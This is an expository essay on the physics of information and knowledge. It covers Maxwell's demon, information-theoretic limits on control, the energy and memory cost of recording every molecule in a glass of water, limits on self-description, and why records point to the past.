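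The argument allows for a being born with only correct beliefs. The data-processing inequality prevents mutual information between a being and the world from growing without interaction, but a being can start life with some. Inherited knowledge still comes from earlier interaction. Ebtekar and Hutter describe genes as a record of the environments in which earlier generations lived. The interaction took place when individuals with less suitable genes left fewer offspring. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each able to store at most 2 bits, so it can hold no more than about 6 billion bits. Those bits can describe only lasting features of the world, not where a particular molecule is today.

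An agent needs no mutual information about something that never varies. If every cylinder had its molecule on the left, a demon built to assume so would always be right. It would gain work from each cylinder, but only because the molecules' positions were never uncertain.

Mathematical truths also have no entropy. The millionth digit of pi could not have been different, so someone who works it out gains no information by Shannon's measure. Yudkowsky sets such truths aside, noting that a reversible computer can find them using arbitrarily little energy. The calculation may still take a lot of time and memory.

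An agent can deduce a lot from a small amount of information. An astronomer can use a few photographs of the planets and the laws of motion to calculate where the planets will be years from now. The calculation adds no information about the planets, but it makes the information in the photographs usable. Twenty yes-or-no answers can identify one possibility among a million. A single bit can settle which of two theories is right, and therefore which of their conflicting predictions are right.

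### How much knowledge adds to control

Lloyd (1989), in *Use of mutual information to decrease entropy*, calculated that a demon can lower the entropy of its surroundings by at most the difference between the maximum entropy its memory can hold and the memory's initial entropy. For a blank one-terabyte drive, this is 8 trillion bits, enough to take about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ joules of heat out of 250 grams of water at 300 kelvin. This would cool the water by 22 trillionths of a degree. Lloyd concluded that a demon with a memory of human scale could reduce a gas's entropy only negligibly. The proof makes an exception for systems that are already highly correlated with their environment.

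Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, derived a limit for any device that controls something:

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I

ΔH_open is the most entropy that a controller can remove from a system without measuring it, whatever the system's starting probabilities. ΔH_closed is the most it can remove if it measures the system first, and I is the mutual information it gains from the measurement. Each bit of this information lets the controller remove at most one more bit of entropy.

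A reading lowers the controller's uncertainty about the system by I on average. For any given reading, the action the controller then chooses can do no better than a blind one, so it removes at most ΔH_open more. Someone who doesn't know the reading will be at least as uncertain about the result as the controller.

Suppose the system is a random bit, and the controller can only flip it or leave it alone. Flipping it blindly can't lower its entropy, so ΔH_open is zero. If the controller has a gauge that is right nine times in ten, it can flip the bit whenever the gauge shows 1. The bit then ends up at 0 nine times in ten, and its entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47. The reduction of 0.53 bits equals the information the gauge gives about the bit.

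If the controller can also reset the bit and push its entropy into the surroundings, it needs no information. A refrigerator cools food this way without registering where any molecule is. A controller needs to know a system's state only when no action chosen without that knowledge would achieve the same control.

These limits make it possible to infer what an agent knows from what it does. *Proof Explained* notes that if an agent removes more entropy than the best blind policy could, its actions must share at least as much information with the environment as the difference. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* gives the everyday example of noise-cancelling headphones, which pick up outside sound and play an inverted copy. This works much better than padding alone, and it is possible only because the headphones' internal state is closely correlated with the incoming sound.

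*Do-Divergence* proves a related theorem without assuming the second law. It compares the results a demon gets with those it would get if it took the same mix of actions regardless of its observations. The relative entropy between the two sets of results can't exceed the mutual information between the demon's observations and its actions. A demon that sorts n molecules into one half of a box must therefore take actions that reflect at least n bits of its observations. The theorem doesn't specify how much energy those bits require, so it can't explain why a demon fails to make a net gain.

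In a chaotic system, an agent needs a steady supply of information to stop its uncertainty from growing. Touchette and Lloyd consider the logistic map, a formula that turns each number x between 0 and 1 into the next number, rx(1 − x). When r is 4, a small uncertainty in x doubles on average with each step. A controller that can only make small adjustments to r needs about 1 bit of information per step to hold x near a target.

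To predict x a hundred steps ahead, an agent would need about 100 extra bits in its first measurement. Resetting those bits takes only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, but the measurement would have to be 10³⁰ times as precise. No instrument could come close to that, so precision limits the forecast long before energy does.

### Knowing every molecule in a glass of water

Yudkowsky imagines a saint named Laplace who reveals the exact position and velocity of every molecule in a glass of hot water. He says the water is then colder in a thermodynamic sense, because someone with this knowledge could extract electricity from it and leave an ice cube. Several readers objected that a thermometer would still read the same. They are right, because the information doesn't change how the water affects a thermometer or anything else. But it does let its owner extract work from the water, as Yudkowsky says. The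 entropy that has fallen is the joint entropy of the water and the owner's memory.

Quantum mechanics gives a glass of water a finite number of distinguishable states, so a finite number of bits can specify its state, whereas exact positions would take infinitely many digits to write down. The entropy of liquid water at room temperature is about 70 joules per kelvin per mole. A 250-gram glass contains 13.9 moles, so its entropy is about 970 joules per kelvin. Dividing by k ln 2 gives about 10²⁶ bits, or 12 bits per molecule.

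Resetting a memory that held such a record would give off at least 0.29 megajoules at 300 kelvin. A two-kilowatt kettle uses that much in about two and a half minutes. The owner of the record could extract at most the same amount of work with it, and so would make no net gain. Here are some smaller records for comparison:

| What the memory holds | Bits | Least heat to reset it at 300 K |
|---|---|---|
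| One yes-or-no answer | 1 | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J |
| As much as a human genome can store | 6 × 10⁹ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ J |
| A full one-terabyte drive | 8 × 10¹² | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ J |
| 44 million such drives | 3.5 × 10²⁰ | 1 J |
| Every molecule in 250 g of water | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 290,000 J |

Finding enough blank memory would be harder than finding the energy. The record would fill about 13 trillion one-terabyte drives, more than 1,500 for every person on Earth. Storing it at one bit per carbon atom would take about two kilograms of carbon, eight times the weight of the water.

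The agent would also have to finish measuring within half a trillionth of a second, before the arrangement of the molecules changes. A water molecule at this temperature moves at roughly 640 metres per second, and its neighbours are about 0.3 nanometres away. Light takes nearly 500 times as long to cross a seven-centimetre glass, so the measuring devices would have to be spread throughout the water and all act at once. Devices working that fast would dissipate far more energy than the minimum.

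If the water were perfectly isolated, the agent could keep a complete record up to date by calculation. But the molecules in the wall of the glass move too, and every collision with them makes the record less accurate unless the record includes the wall.

An agent can know a few chosen facts exactly despite these limits. To learn whether the water is hot, or whether anyone has added salt, it needs only a few bits and can ignore nearly all of the other 10²⁶ bits.

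### Recording a world that includes the recorder

An agent's memory can't hold more bits about the rest of the world than it has room for. If everything that exists could hold N bits, and none of them were predictable, the agent would have to turn N/2 of those bits into blank memory to record the other N/2.

The agent would have more trouble recording itself. Suppose it has 10 bits of memory and sets aside 4 of them to describe all 10. The memory has 1,024 possible states but only 16 possible descriptions, so each description covers 64 states on average. The same problem arises whenever a part has to describe a larger whole. A short description can still be complete if the memory follows a simple pattern, but not if it is full of unpredictable observations. The agent can still copy any chosen part of itself into another part that is large enough and blank.

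Extra memory doesn't remove every limit on self-knowledge. The physicist David Wolpert argues in *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I* that infallible computation is impossible. Suppose a machine has to predict whether its own lamp will be dark, and must answer by lighting the lamp for yes or leaving it dark for no. Either answer makes the prediction wrong, however much memory and energy the machine has.

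### Why records are of the past

A beach can show the footprints of yesterday's walkers but not tomorrow's, although the laws of mechanics work equally well in both directions of time. *Memory Systems, the Epistemic Arrow of Time, and the Second Law* (Wolpert and Kipper, 2024) traces this difference to the need for a blank memory.

An agent can learn about other times by calculation, without a blank memory. If it knows which program a computer is running, it can use the present contents of one part of the computer's memory to work out what another part held earlier or will hold later. To do this, it must know how the rest of the system behaves.

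Interpreting a photograph requires much less knowledge, because the viewer only has to know that the film was once unexposed. The difference between the blank film and its present state shows what light reached it in between. On a beach, the tide creates the blank state by smoothing the sand, so a single line of footprints shows that someone has walked past since the last high tide. Smoothing turns many possible patterns of sand into one, just as erasure does with records, and it raises the total entropy of the sand and the waves. Processes like this run in only one direction of time, so the blank state lies in the past and the recorded event comes after it. Wolpert and Kipper find it plausible that such a memory can't be of the future, but they have no formal proof.

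A memory is "blank" here if its state is known, even if that state is untidy. In another of their examples, stones have fallen from the roof of a cave and lie scattered at random. If some of them spell "Help!", a visitor can infer that a person has been there. The scattered stones are the blank memory, even though they have a higher entropy than the message.

Rovelli (2020), in *Memory and entropy*, explains why nature is full of traces that nobody arranged. In Rovelli's model, fast, heavy balls fly around a room where pendulums hang almost still. If one pendulum is swinging widely, a ball must have hit it recently. This works under three conditions:

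- The balls and pendulums interact so rarely that they take a long time to reach the same temperature.
- The balls are "hotter" than the pendulums, meaning that they have more energy on average.
- A pendulum keeps swinging for at least as long as the trace has to last.

If the balls and pendulums were at the same temperature, a pendulum would be as likely to lose energy in a collision as to gain it, and an observer would learn nothing from its swing. Brillouin's demon needed a torch hotter than the gas for a similar reason.

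Rovelli estimates the most information, in nats, that such a memory can hold:

I < [C(T_e − T_m)²/(kT_eT_m)] × (1 − e^(−τ_m/τ_em))

C is the memory's heat capacity, and T_e and T_m are the temperatures of the environment and the memory. τ_m is how long a trace lasts, and τ_em is how long the memory and environment take to reach the same temperature. For a memory at 300 kelvin with a heat capacity of 1 joule per kelvin, in surroundings at 310 kelvin, the limit is about 10¹⁸ bits if τ_em is a hundred times τ_m. The limit is zero if the temperatures are equal.

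In *Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy* (2024), Rovelli states more generally that a trace can fix an amount of information I about the past only if entropy rises by about kI. He derives this limit for traces left by heat flowing from a hotter system to a colder one, and it does not hold for all records. Bennett's magnet can copy a bit slowly without creating entropy, because the operator has prepared the magnet in a known state. Rovelli's three conditions are enough to produce records, as he says, but records can also arise in other ways.

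Ebtekar and Hutter object to Wolpert and Kipper on similar grounds. Blanking nearly any real memory creates entropy, but so does nearly every other physical process, and Bennett showed that blanking need not create any in principle. *Information dynamics and the arrow of time* (2021) had already argued that the second law alone can't explain the direction of memory.

Ebtekar and Hutter start from cause and effect instead. They define a record as something that encodes the state of another system at some other time, however that system behaves. In their example, a system takes a random step of −1, 0 or 1, copies its position into a blank memory, and then takes another random step. The memory has 1.58 bits of information about the position at the moment of copying, and keeps them wherever the system goes next, but it has only 0.61 bits about the position one step later. No memory design could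 increase the 0.61 bits, because the second step is independent of everything in the memory.

In reverse, the system would wander to exactly the recorded position without any contact with the memory. The model's microscopic laws allow this, but it doesn't happen in the forward direction because Ebtekar and Hutter assume that microscopic details start out random and independent of each other. They acknowledge that this is a toy model and that they can't yet say how far the real universe resembles it.

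Mlodinow and Brun (2013), in *On the Relation between the Psychological and Thermodynamic Arrows of Time*, tried to show that even a memory that creates no entropy must align with the second law's direction of time. They require a memory to be able to record more than one possible event without anyone fine-tuning it and the system together. The physicist Lorenzo Maccone, whom Ball quotes in *Why We Can’t Remember the Future*, suspected them of tacitly assuming a direction of time by letting the memory follow the system only forwards.

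All these accounts leave open how the agent can know that its memory was blank. Checking would take another record, which needs a memory that was itself once blank. The philosophers David Albert and Barry Loewer end this regress by appealing to the universe's very low initial entropy, which makes it likely that later memories started out in the right state. Wolpert and Kipper are sympathetic but find a gap in the usual argument. If entropy follows a time-symmetric random process, and we fix its values at the Big Bang and today, its expected value in the very recent past can be slightly higher than today's. They expect this effect to be negligible in a universe as large as ours, but have not calculated it.

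People trusted footprints long before anyone had heard of the Big Bang. Wolpert and Kipper suggest that natural selection built suitable assumptions into our brains. An agent can't avoid making some assumption of this kind. Ebtekar and Hutter point out that considering every state of the universe equally likely amounts to assuming that the universe has already reached equilibrium. An agent that did this would have to treat every apparent record as a chance fluctuation, and no observation could change its mind.
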